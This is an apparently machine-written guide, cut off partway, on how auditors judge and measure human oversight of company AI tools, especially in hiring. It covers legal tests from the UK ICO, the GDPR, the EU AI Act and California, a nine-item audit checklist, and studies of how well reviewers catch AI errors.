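# Human oversight as a criterion in audits of company AI: how to judge, measure and weight it

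## What an audit of human oversight examines

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. Companies cite it as a safeguard in privacy notices, contracts and sales material, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. An audit of human oversight checks how much of that safeguard exists by comparing the company's claim with what its staff do. The auditor reports to someone who has to rely on the claim, such as a customer, a regulator, an investor or sometimes the company's own board.

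An audit of human oversight mainly examines the reviewer, the person the company assigns to check AI outputs and to accept, change or stop them. The auditor looks at what the reviewer sees, how long they have to check an output, and what happens when they disagree with it. The AI's accuracy also matters.

### In the loop and on the loop

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must act on each AI output before it takes effect. For example, when an AI system drafts replies for a complaints desk, an employee must read each draft and press "send" before it goes out. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. A bank's fraud filter usually works this way. It blocks suspicious card payments within a second, and an analyst monitors the blocks, releases payments that look legitimate and can switch the filter off.

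In a talk included in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg describes other arrangements, such as AI that only supports a human decision and human review after an affected person contests the output. People may check every output or only a sample. She points out that the AI Act's idea of oversight is much narrower than the full range of arrangements because it concerns people who can intervene while the system is in use, for instance by stopping it or overriding its output.

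According to Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), "in the loop" began as an engineering term for a human who could halt the system, and policymakers later adopted "on the loop" to put more distance between people and machines. That motive is hard to check, but the distance is real and shows in when a person can intervene. The complaints employee can prevent a bad reply, while the fraud analyst can only shorten the trouble for a customer whose card the filter has already refused.

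Giving one arrangement more points than the other on the label alone would still be a mistake. *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One*, by the lawyers Loring and Baptista (2026), describes four people who could all count as "in the loop": one evaluates the underlying evidence independently, one reviews the AI's recommendation, one sees only the exceptions the system flags, and one merely appears in the workflow. An alert analyst on the loop may well protect more customers than the fourth person.

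### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent attempt to define human oversight. Twenty researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law wrote the preprint, which grew out of the same seminar. The preprint defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because the activity is deliberate, someone has to assign the role, train the person and give them a place in the organisation, so an employee who happens to notice odd results is useful but isn't an oversight arrangement.

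By this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. This is the right goal, but it is hard to audit because a harm that a reviewer prevented often leaves no trace. Assessors will mostly rely on indirect evidence, such as whether reviewers could have noticed an error and whether they notice errors in tests.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three forms of effectiveness, each more demanding than the one before:

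- Handover: people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. They need to know enough about the situation to take control safely.
- Error detection: people notice an inadequate output and decide whether to override it. Success depends on whether the error is detectable at all, whether this reviewer can spot it, and whether the available remedy works.
- Synergy: people step in on wrong outputs and leave sound ones alone, up to the point where human and AI together do better than either would alone.

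Error detection is easy to mistake for synergy. Suppose the AI at the complaints desk drafts 100 replies, of which 10 are wrong. An employee corrects 6 of the wrong replies but introduces errors into 8 good ones. The company can truthfully report that its human review caught most of the AI's errors, but it has sent out 12 wrong replies, 2 more than the AI would have sent alone.

Before scoring human oversight, an assessor should find out what the company claims it can do. The claim that people can take over when the system fails is modest, and the assessor can check it by looking at what happens during a failure. The claim that people will catch the system's errors needs much more support, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

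### Three layers of oversight

A reviewer who handles one case at a time cannot see everything that can go wrong, so Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks at many outputs together and leads to changes in the AI system, the task or the organisation. Compliance oversight enforces the law and the company's contracts.

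In a constructed hiring example, applicants record answers to interview questions, software transcribes the recordings, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants rates each person's fit from 0 to 100 percent. The known weakness is poor audio, which causes transcription errors. These errors multiply when English is not the applicant's first language, and they can lower the rating. A hiring manager provides the real-time layer of oversight. A warning tool shows the manager the audio quality and the transcription error rate, and the manager can ignore the rating and assess the applicant independently. A technician provides the systemic layer by tracking whether ratings shift for particular groups of applicants. Compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is a fairness problem. Both the technician and the compliance officers can stop the rating module.

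The division makes sense because no single layer of oversight can catch and correct every problem. A hiring manager who watches one interview cannot tell that a whole group scores lower on average, and a technician who reads the averages cannot correct a decision about this week's applicant. An assessor who tests only the reviewers will therefore miss much of a company's oversight, or the lack of it. In a small firm, one person may fill both roles, reviewing individual cases and reporting the patterns.

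To check whether the framework was feasible and useful in practice, co-authors filled in its template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The hiring case usefully showed that two formally designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The exercise gives no evidence, however, that companies with all three layers make fewer bad decisions. An assessor can safely use the framework to decide where to look, but the research does not support awarding points for each layer that exists on an organisation chart.

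### Who assesses whom

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (International Organization for Standardization, 2026) sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the company. In a first-party audit, a company audits itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or another outside party with an interest in the company audits it. For example, a bank might audit the firm that screens its job applicants. Third-party audits include certification audits and audits that a statute or regulator requires.

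An audit's name is not enough to establish its independence. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on its authors' practice of auditing hiring tools under a New York City law, treats a review by an outside contractor as self-assessment unless there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. It allows the audited company to pay for the audit, as is normal in finance, if the safeguards are rigorous.

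The same work distinguishes two ways of getting evidence. In direct assessment, the auditor carries out the tests. In indirect verification, the company tests itself, and the auditor judges the quality of its procedures and records. To audit oversight, an auditor might give the reviewers test cases or read the company's report of its own test. Indirect verification is cheaper at scale, but direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping.

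Assessments also differ in their results. Certification gives a pass or fail against fixed criteria, while a rating gives a grade on a scale. A pass or fail is easier for a buyer to act on. A grade is more useful for comparing companies because it can separate one that barely passes from one that does the job well, if the assessor has enough evidence to tell them apart. Assessors often lack that evidence. A rating body that works only from published policies, for example, is grading the policies rather than how oversight works in practice. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires formal access to the system and does not count outside evaluations without adequate access as audits in the usual sense.

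### Why one product can earn two scores

The provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work. Under the AI Act, as Lauber-Rönsberg explains in the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, the provider must determine suitable oversight measures and either build them into the system or leave them for the deployer to carry out under the instructions for use. The deployer must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. *Human review*, a page of audit guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists separate review processes for provider and deployer among the ways to meet the regulator's expectations.

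Gaube and colleagues group the conditions for effective oversight into human factors (knowledge, skill, motivation), technical factors (the reliability of the model, the interface, the warnings) and organisational factors (time, resources, clear responsibilities). The provider supplies much of the technical part, and the deployer supplies nearly all the rest. An auditor therefore cannot give a product a single oversight score that applies to every company using it.

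Two companies could buy the same software for drafting replies to complaints but oversee it very differently. At one, employees see the customer's full history, have handled complaints for years and answer to a manager who wants to hear about bad drafts. At the other, temporary staff see only the draft, and their bonus depends on the number of replies sent. Gaube and colleagues say that productivity targets like this, which reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs, undermine oversight. The second company deserves a much lower score, even though it uses the same software.

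Even a careful deployer can't oversee a product well if its screen hides the facts a reviewer needs. An assessor of the provider should ask whether the product makes good oversight possible, and an assessor of the deployer should ask whether the deployer carries it out.

### Three questions about a control

The example from here on is an invented employer that uses an AI tool to score 10,000 job applications a year. The employer bought the tool from a vendor, so the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The tool proposes an interview or a rejection for each application, and two reviewers confirm or change each result. On paper, this is a human-in-the-loop arrangement. The employer's policy covers it in one sentence: "All outputs are reviewed by a human."

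An auditor would treat that sentence as a claim about a control, meaning a measure that keeps a risk in check, and would ask whether the control is well designed, whether it is in place, and whether it worked over the period. These questions are older than AI and match how the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covers the design, implementation and operation of controls in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). GAO also separates policies, which state what management expects, from procedures, the actions that put policies into effect, and so far the employer has shown the auditor only a policy.

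An audit first examines the design of the oversight. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies in the United States. Under its standard *AS 2201*, the auditor asks whether a control would meet its objective if people with the necessary authority and competence ran it as prescribed. The employer's sentence prescribes too little to answer that. Loring and Baptista list eight elements that a working control needs: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. The sentence gives a trigger ("all outputs") and, loosely, an actor ("a human"), but omits the other six. An auditor can't tell from it whether reviewers read the application or only the score, whether they may overrule the tool without asking anyone, or whether the applicant gets the rejection before or after the review. These details determine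 whether the design allows meaningful human involvement, in which a person has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. Legal tests of that idea differ in detail.

To check whether the control is in place, the auditor follows an application from its arrival to the letter the applicant receives, using the same screens and documents as the staff. Auditors call this a walkthrough. It can immediately show that the workflow contradicts the policy. For example, if the software released every result automatically at midnight, reviewed or not, the employer would be running a human-on-the-loop arrangement, whatever its policy said.

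The third question is whether there is evidence of operating effectiveness, meaning that a control worked in practice over a period and was not just well designed. The PCAOB ranks tests by the evidence they ordinarily yield, from least to most: asking people, observing them, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Testing over a longer period gives more evidence, and an auditor needs less evidence to find that a control failed than to find that it worked. A control can deviate now and then and still count as effective.

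Suppose the employer produces a log of 10,000 confirmations, one for each application. The log would make the sentence in the policy literally true, but it would also be consistent with nominal oversight, which is review that exists on paper or as a click but does not affect outcomes. Loring and Baptista note that an approval record may show that someone approved without showing what information they had or whether they made an independent evaluation. To learn more, the auditor has to find wrong results and see what the two reviewers did with them.

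Re-performance, the strongest kind of evidence on PCAOB's list, is less conclusive for hiring decisions than for financial records. When a second accountant redoes a bank reconciliation, the balance either agrees or it doesn't, but two competent recruiters can disagree about the same application without either having made a mistake. To measure how many errors the employer's reviewers catch, the employer and the auditor need a standard for what counts as a wrong result, and they need it before they look at the reviewers' answers.

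## Deciding whether human involvement is meaningful

Before measuring how many errors reviewers catch, an auditor should check that they are in a position to catch any. Data protection law has the most developed tests for this, because in the UK and the EU a company's duties depend on whether a person took a real part in a decision. The EU's AI Act and California's privacy rules also have tests. Lawmakers wrote these tests for different purposes, and none has a pass mark, so an auditor can't simply pick one and apply it.

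### The ICO's draft criteria

Under the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept after Brexit, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced that wording without spelling out what "meaningful" requires. The regulator's draft answer is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The person involved should:

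- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

An assessor should check separately whether a reviewer is able to influence an outcome and whether they have the authority to alter it. A reviewer may have a button that changes the result but need a manager's approval for every use, or have full authority on paper but software that accepts only "confirm". Training is probably the hardest item for a company that buys its AI, since the vendor may disclose little about the system's logic. The last item rules out a reviewer who sees only a score.

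The ICO calls the list non-exhaustive and wants people to apply it every time they make a decision about someone. It therefore rejects ad hoc spot checks, because the unchecked decisions would have no meaningful human involvement. This reasoning holds if the question is whether a particular applicant had a reviewer. But a careful study of a few hundred rejections can reveal more about a tool's errors than a glance at all of them, although applicants outside the sample still go without a review.

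To be meaningfully involved, a person must act before the company applies the decision, while the recommendation can still change. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits in real time and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. This appeals process is valuable, but the original decisions are solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement either. Companies should keep a record of how the person took part.

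The ICO's example of good practice is less detailed than its criteria. An attendance system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. The example leaves open whether the manager would notice a faulty clock, or has ever decided against a warning. If a company describes the same process, an assessor should ask about both.

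Some automated results fall outside the rules. Software that rejects a payment card because the shop doesn't take that brand is applying a choice that a person made earlier. The ICO's *Key findings*, a chapter of its 2026 report on recruitment, treats yes-or-no screening questions, such as whether an applicant has the right to work in the UK, the same way. Scoring an applicant by analysing their answers is different, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* counts shortlisting, recommending for interview and rejecting as recruitment decisions. The assessor also has to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's traits or behaviour. The ICO warns that reviewers often find profiling difficult to explain or challenge, so a reviewer needs to be better equipped to assess a personality score than a count of late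 arrivals.

These criteria are still a draft, although the statutory phrase they interpret has been in force since February 2026. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on them on 29 May. In August, Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) reported that the regulator had promised final guidance that summer, and that a statutory code, which courts would have to take into account, was unlikely to take effect until 2027. Neither seems to have been published by mid-November. The contents list of the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still includes "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products", and Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) described the code as forthcoming on 9 November. An assessor who uses the five criteria should call them draft guidance and give their date.

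### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The UK has loosened this rule. As Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains, a British company can now also rely on its legitimate interests, provided it has safeguards such as telling people about the automated decision and letting them contest it before a human. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. So a UK employer with no meaningful human involvement isn't necessarily breaking the law, but it must give applicants these safeguards.

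The word "solely" is the weak point of Article 22. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, describes legal scholars' worry that companies can avoid the article by having staff rubber-stamp a system's outputs, if any human step is enough to take the system outside it. The EU's data protection authorities tried to close that gap in 2017 with guidance saying that human oversight should be more than a token gesture and should come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

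The Court of Justice of the EU went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had calculated her score, and it gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lenders made the decisions. If the Court had agreed, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the score was calculated and the agency hadn't refused the loan. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was poor.

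The ruling shifts an assessor's attention from who takes the final step to how strongly the score influences the decision. Having a person at the end of the process isn't enough if the score has already determined the outcome. But the Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a high rate of agreement can't serve as that threshold, because a careful, independent reviewer would also agree with an accurate tool most of the time. An assessor can distinguish that reviewer from one who rubber-stamps the score by looking at cases where the tool is wrong.

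The largest recent penalty under Article 22 shows that regulators will punish the absence of a human reviewer, but it leaves open how good a reviewer has to be. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million, almost 2% of its 2025 turnover, for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers' accounts over low ratings or suspected fraud. Mills & Reeve report that Uber has appealed. According to National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, no human assessment took place, so the case did not test the quality of a review.

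### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems even if a person formally makes the final decision. Under data protection law, by contrast, a company that can show meaningful human involvement avoids the rules on automated decisions. The company therefore has a reason to overstate that involvement, and an assessor should read the phrase "decision support" with that in mind.

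Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. In the text that Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, analyse, shortly before the law's formal adoption, these are the abilities to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions;
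- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

Article 26 contains the deployer's matching duty to choose suitable people and support them.

All five are abilities that staff can have without using, so an assessor who has checked Article 14 has mostly checked the design. Sterz and colleagues also find the list uneven. The stop mechanism is concrete, but "understanding" can be interpreted in many ways. Automation bias gets its own item, although exhaustion and low motivation can be just as harmful. The list also mentions understanding the system's output but not its input, which matters in hiring because a garbled transcript can still produce a clear score.

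The Act's duties for high-risk systems now apply from later dates. Recruitment tools generally fall under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, for which National Law Review gives a date of 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028. Until the relevant date, an assessor can assess a system against Article 14 but can't report a breach of it.

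### California's definition

California's privacy agency has written the shortest of these tests. Its regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

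The middle part is stricter than its British counterpart. A reviewer who rechecks the data the tool used may satisfy the ICO's wording. In California, the reviewer must also look at relevant information the tool didn't process, such as a covering letter. "Analyse" also describes an action, so a reviewer who only has training and authority doesn't meet the requirement.

### Where the tests agree and differ

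All four tests require a person who understands the output and has the power to depart from it. They differ mostly in what the assessor examines and when the person has to act.

| Test | What the assessor examines | When the person must act | Legal force | If human involvement is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO draft guidance | Each decision about a person | Before the company applies the decision | Draft guidance on a binding law | The company owes safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
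| GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA | Each decision, including a score on which others draw strongly | Before the decision; later review is a safeguard | Binding law and case law | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| AI Act Article 14 | The system and the arrangements for overseeing it | While the system is in use | Binding law; applies to hiring tools from 2 December 2027 | The provider or deployer breaches a duty |
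| California | How the business uses the output to make a decision | While making the decision, or while able to change it | Binding regulation; existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 | Duties on notice, opt-out and access apply, with exceptions |

The same arrangement can pass one test and fail another. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, for example, software might reject weak applications immediately while a trained analyst monitors the pattern of rejections and can halt the software. The AI Act might accept this as oversight if it suits the risk. Under the ICO's draft criteria, however, every rejection would be solely automated, because nobody looked at the applicant before the company rejected them.

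Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can change the outcome of the initial decision, from second-degree overseers, who review and correct it afterwards. Both can reduce harm, but an assessor shouldn't let a strong appeals team make up for a lack of first-degree overseers, since an appeal only helps the applicants who lodge one.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

The legal tests grew out of separate debates and seem disconnected. Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, start instead from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can reliably reduce a risk only if some available action would avert it and the person knows about both the risk and the action, is able to carry the action out, and wants to. The group derives four conditions from this and holds that a person oversees a system effectively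 if and only if all four are met.

Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. Causal power requires more than the authority described in law, which a company can usually document with a job description. Suppose a reviewer changes a rejection to an interview, but the scheduling software invites only the applicants with the highest scores. The reviewer has authority but no causal power, and the auditor will discover this only by tracing the changed decision through to the applicant.

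Epistemic access means the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. The legal tests already require understanding, but mainly of the system in general, and a trained reviewer can still be ignorant of the case in front of them. Epistemic access covers both the system and the case, including the inputs that Article 14 leaves out.

The group uses "self-control" to mean that the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Someone who is exhausted, or whose task is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, doesn't have it. This condition adds the most to the law. Neither the ICO's five criteria nor California's definition mentions workload. Article 14 comes closest with its item on automation bias, but being aware of a bias doesn't give the person more time for each case.

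The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the person wants to reduce the risk and gives other people's interests suitable weight. The law barely covers motives. Sterz and colleagues give a hiring example in which a manager must guard against unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only remedy for an unfair score is to invite someone who looks weaker on paper. An auditor can't inspect intentions, but can read bonus schemes, targets and job descriptions.

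The ICO's request for records can make reviewers less willing to correct errors. Sterz and colleagues point out that reviewers who have to file a report after overriding the system may let an error pass to avoid the report. Companies can reduce that risk by asking for a short reason for every decision, whether the reviewer agrees with the tool or not.

The group equates the first three conditions with moral responsibility. On this account, if an employer names a reviewer as responsible for every rejection but gives them neither the information nor the time to check, the reviewer isn't morally responsible for the outcome.

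Sterz and colleagues make a conceptual argument without an experiment, and they leave open how much of each condition is enough in a given setting. They also suggest that a support tool could pick out the applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair, leaving fewer cases for the human, which the ICO's draft would not permit. Reviewers might well do better work that way, but no human would have reviewed the applicants the tool set aside. An assessor has to decide whether the company is claiming good oversight of the system or a human decision for each person, and should apply the stricter test to the second claim.

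### What employers claimed and what the ICO found

The best evidence on how these claims hold up in hiring comes from the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which appeared on the same day as the draft guidance. More than 30 employers talked to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. They mostly used automated tools before anyone met the applicant, for example to score CVs, written answers or psychometric tests. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, many of them described their tools as decision support.

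The ICO concluded that many employers were likely relying on solely automated decisions, and so needed more safeguards than they seemed to have. Its *Key findings* described a tension between efficiency and involving a person in each decision about each candidate at each stage, and found it most noticeable when employers were rejecting people. This makes commercial sense, because an employer with thousands of applicants buys a scoring tool largely to avoid reading applications from people it won't hire.

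A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager who sees each candidate's answers and an overall score of red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated. The manager had the information and apparently the power to decide otherwise, but didn't use them for the candidates who most needed a careful review. An auditor who sampled only the green candidates would have missed this.

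Blake Morgan's *When the computer says no* interprets the report to mean that merely shortlisting the highest scores is not meaningful involvement, for the same reason. A person who picks the top 50 from a ranked list feels they are making a decision, but the tool has already chosen the 50.

The ICO says its findings come from voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation, which limits how far they can be generalised. It named no employers or tools, and it examined processes, not outcomes, so the report can't show that applicants with a real reviewer fared better. The word "many" in the findings doesn't give a rate either. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that the regulator also wrote to 16 organisations that were likely to be making automated decisions about candidates, and that they committed to act on its recommendations. Dividing 16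 by 30 would not give a failure rate for British employers, because nobody drew the sample to represent them.

The report is good evidence for the narrower point that employers can sincerely misdescribe their own process, which should make assessors wary of surveys. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. Those figures cover all kinds of AI use and are self-reported. The same assessment notes that many organisations classify their systems as decision support, and infers that fully automated decisions are rare because so many systems keep a human involved. The recruitment findings weaken that inference, because employers had often applied the decision support label wrongly.

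### A checklist for the assessor

The nine items below combine the tests. Coverage and timing come mainly from the ICO's draft, while information and use draw on both that draft and California's definition. Stopping comes from Article 14, and time and incentives come from Sterz and colleagues. For each item, the assessor records "met", "partial", "not met" or "no evidence", using "partial" where the evidence covers only some of the item. The last column applies the checklist to the invented employer, whose AI tool scores 10,000 job applications a year. So far the auditor has the employer's one-sentence policy, a description of the workflow and a log with one confirmation for each application.

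| Item | Evidence that would satisfy it | The invented employer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: a person reviews every decision, rejections included | Each result traces to a named reviewer, and sampled rejections show the same care as sampled interviews | Partial: the log covers all 10,000 applications but doesn't show how carefully anyone looked |
| Timing: the review comes before the applicant is affected | A walkthrough and time stamps show that no letter can leave before the review | No evidence |
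| Information: the reviewer sees the case as well as the score | The review screen shows the full application, the factors behind the score and any warnings | No evidence |
| Understanding: the reviewer knows the tool's limits and the job on offer | Training covers this tool's known errors, and reviewers can explain a sample score and say when they would distrust it | No evidence |
| Authority: the reviewer can change the result, and the change takes effect | A written power to change results without approval, plus changed results followed through to the applicant | Partial: reviewers may confirm or change results, but nobody has traced a change |
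| Time: the workload allows attention to each case | Planned hours match a realistic reading time per application | No evidence: two reviewers share 10,000 applications, hours unknown |
| Incentives: the reviewer has no reason to wave results through | Targets, bonuses and appraisals don't reward speed or agreement, and no second role conflicts with the first | No evidence |
| Use: the reviewer exercises independent judgement | Recorded reasons refer to the application, and reviewers correct wrong results in a test | No evidence: a confirmation records a click |
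| Stopping: someone can suspend the tool | A named person has the power and the means, and has used or rehearsed them | No evidence |

Two items have partial evidence and seven have none. The auditor can't conclude from this that oversight is nominal, because the two reviewers may be reading every application closely and the employer may never have written down how they work. But the employer made the claim, so it has to supply the evidence. For now, the auditor can only report that the employer hasn't shown meaningful human involvement.

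A failure on one item can make the others irrelevant, so adding them up at this stage would be a mistake. For example, a reviewer's excellent training doesn't help an applicant whose rejection went out before anyone opened the file. The auditor should therefore begin by walking through one rejected application to establish when the review happens and what the reviewer sees. The auditor can also have a reviewer change the result in a test copy of the system to check whether the change reaches the applicant's letter. Time and use take longer to establish because they require workload records and tests with known errors.

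In the meantime, the employer in this example shouldn't tell applicants that a person decides. If it recruits in the UK, it would be prudent to treat its rejections as automated decisions until it can show otherwise. That means telling applicants about the tool and letting those it rejects challenge the result and have a person review it.

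## How well people catch the errors of AI systems

An assessor can use the checklist to establish whether reviewers are in a position to catch errors. How often people in that position do catch them has to be measured, and it varies greatly with the task, the information they have and the quality of the AI.

Many studies compare people who have AI support with people who work without it, which shows whether the AI helps people. But a company that wants credit for human review is claiming that its people improve on the AI. To support that claim, a study also has to measure how well the AI does alone, and most studies don't.

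### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The loss was −0.23 in Hedges' g (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is conventionally a small effect. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

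The loss came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). Creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, showed a gain (g = +0.19), but with only 34 results Vaccaro and colleagues couldn't distinguish that gain from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation is a decision task. In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as in a human-in-the-loop arrangement.

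Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered even more. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. In one experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When the same researchers used the same set-up with pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves over the AI. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits both results.

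This is awkward for a company that bought an AI system because it was more accurate than its staff, since those staff are unlikely to improve on the system's decisions. They may still be worth having for other reasons, such as taking over when the system fails. But an assessor shouldn't assume that adding a reviewer makes decisions more accurate. An assessor also shouldn't deduct points from a particular company because of the −0.23. The experiments' results varied enormously, by much more than chance would explain, and researchers mostly built their own tasks and platforms instead of studying people at work.

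The same pattern appears with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with almost entirely new studies. Across 420 papers, people with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall is larger than in 2024, but that isn't evidence of a decline, because the confidence intervals overlap and the studies are different. The new figures also need some caution because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

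In the update, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, even when compared with the better of the two alone. This may be a better way to organise the work than most review, in which the AI makes a complete decision and a person then makes the same decision again. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that comparisons across studies can't establish cause, and their 2024 analysis found only three experiments that had divided up the task in advance.

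### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Some of the best field evidence that staff can catch an AI's errors comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-protection hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which calls to investigate. Because of the fault, the model sometimes received wrong data, often zeros in place of a family's real records, so staff sometimes saw wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced.

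Workers were good at noticing scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, because the county went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases in that band with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

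Workers were less good at noticing scores that were too high. The tool flagged the cases it scored as highest-risk, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Staff chose not to investigate 43% of the cases flagged by mistake, but they also chose not to investigate 34% of all flagged cases. Much of that 43% was therefore probably ordinary disagreement that would have happened whether or not the flag was a mistake. An assessor who counted every rejected mistake as a detected one would give the staff too much credit. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found little sign that workers corrected overestimates.

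The study is retrospective, and many of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong. The "right" score is what the tool would have shown with correct data, which isn't the same as the child's actual risk. But unlike most laboratory experiments, the study covers trained staff who were making real decisions and didn't know that anyone would later study the fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well because they could still hear the allegations and look up the family's records. When the tool's input was a wrong zero, they could find the real history. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. These explanations are plausible, but nobody varied the conditions to test them.

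### Trials with child-protection staff

Randomised trials give firmer evidence that staff can use a risk score well than that they catch its mistakes. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with a sample of 4,681 in an American county where teams of social workers decide which families to investigate. For a random part of the sample, the teams could consult or ignore an algorithm's prediction of whether the child would end up in foster care. Children in that group later had 29% fewer hospitalisations for injuries than the other children, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups.

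The teams did more than follow the score to get this result. They identified children whom the algorithm rated high-risk but who later suffered little harm, and their notes show that they paid more attention to information the algorithm didn't cover, such as new details in the current call. One explanation is that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history and left more time for the allegation itself.

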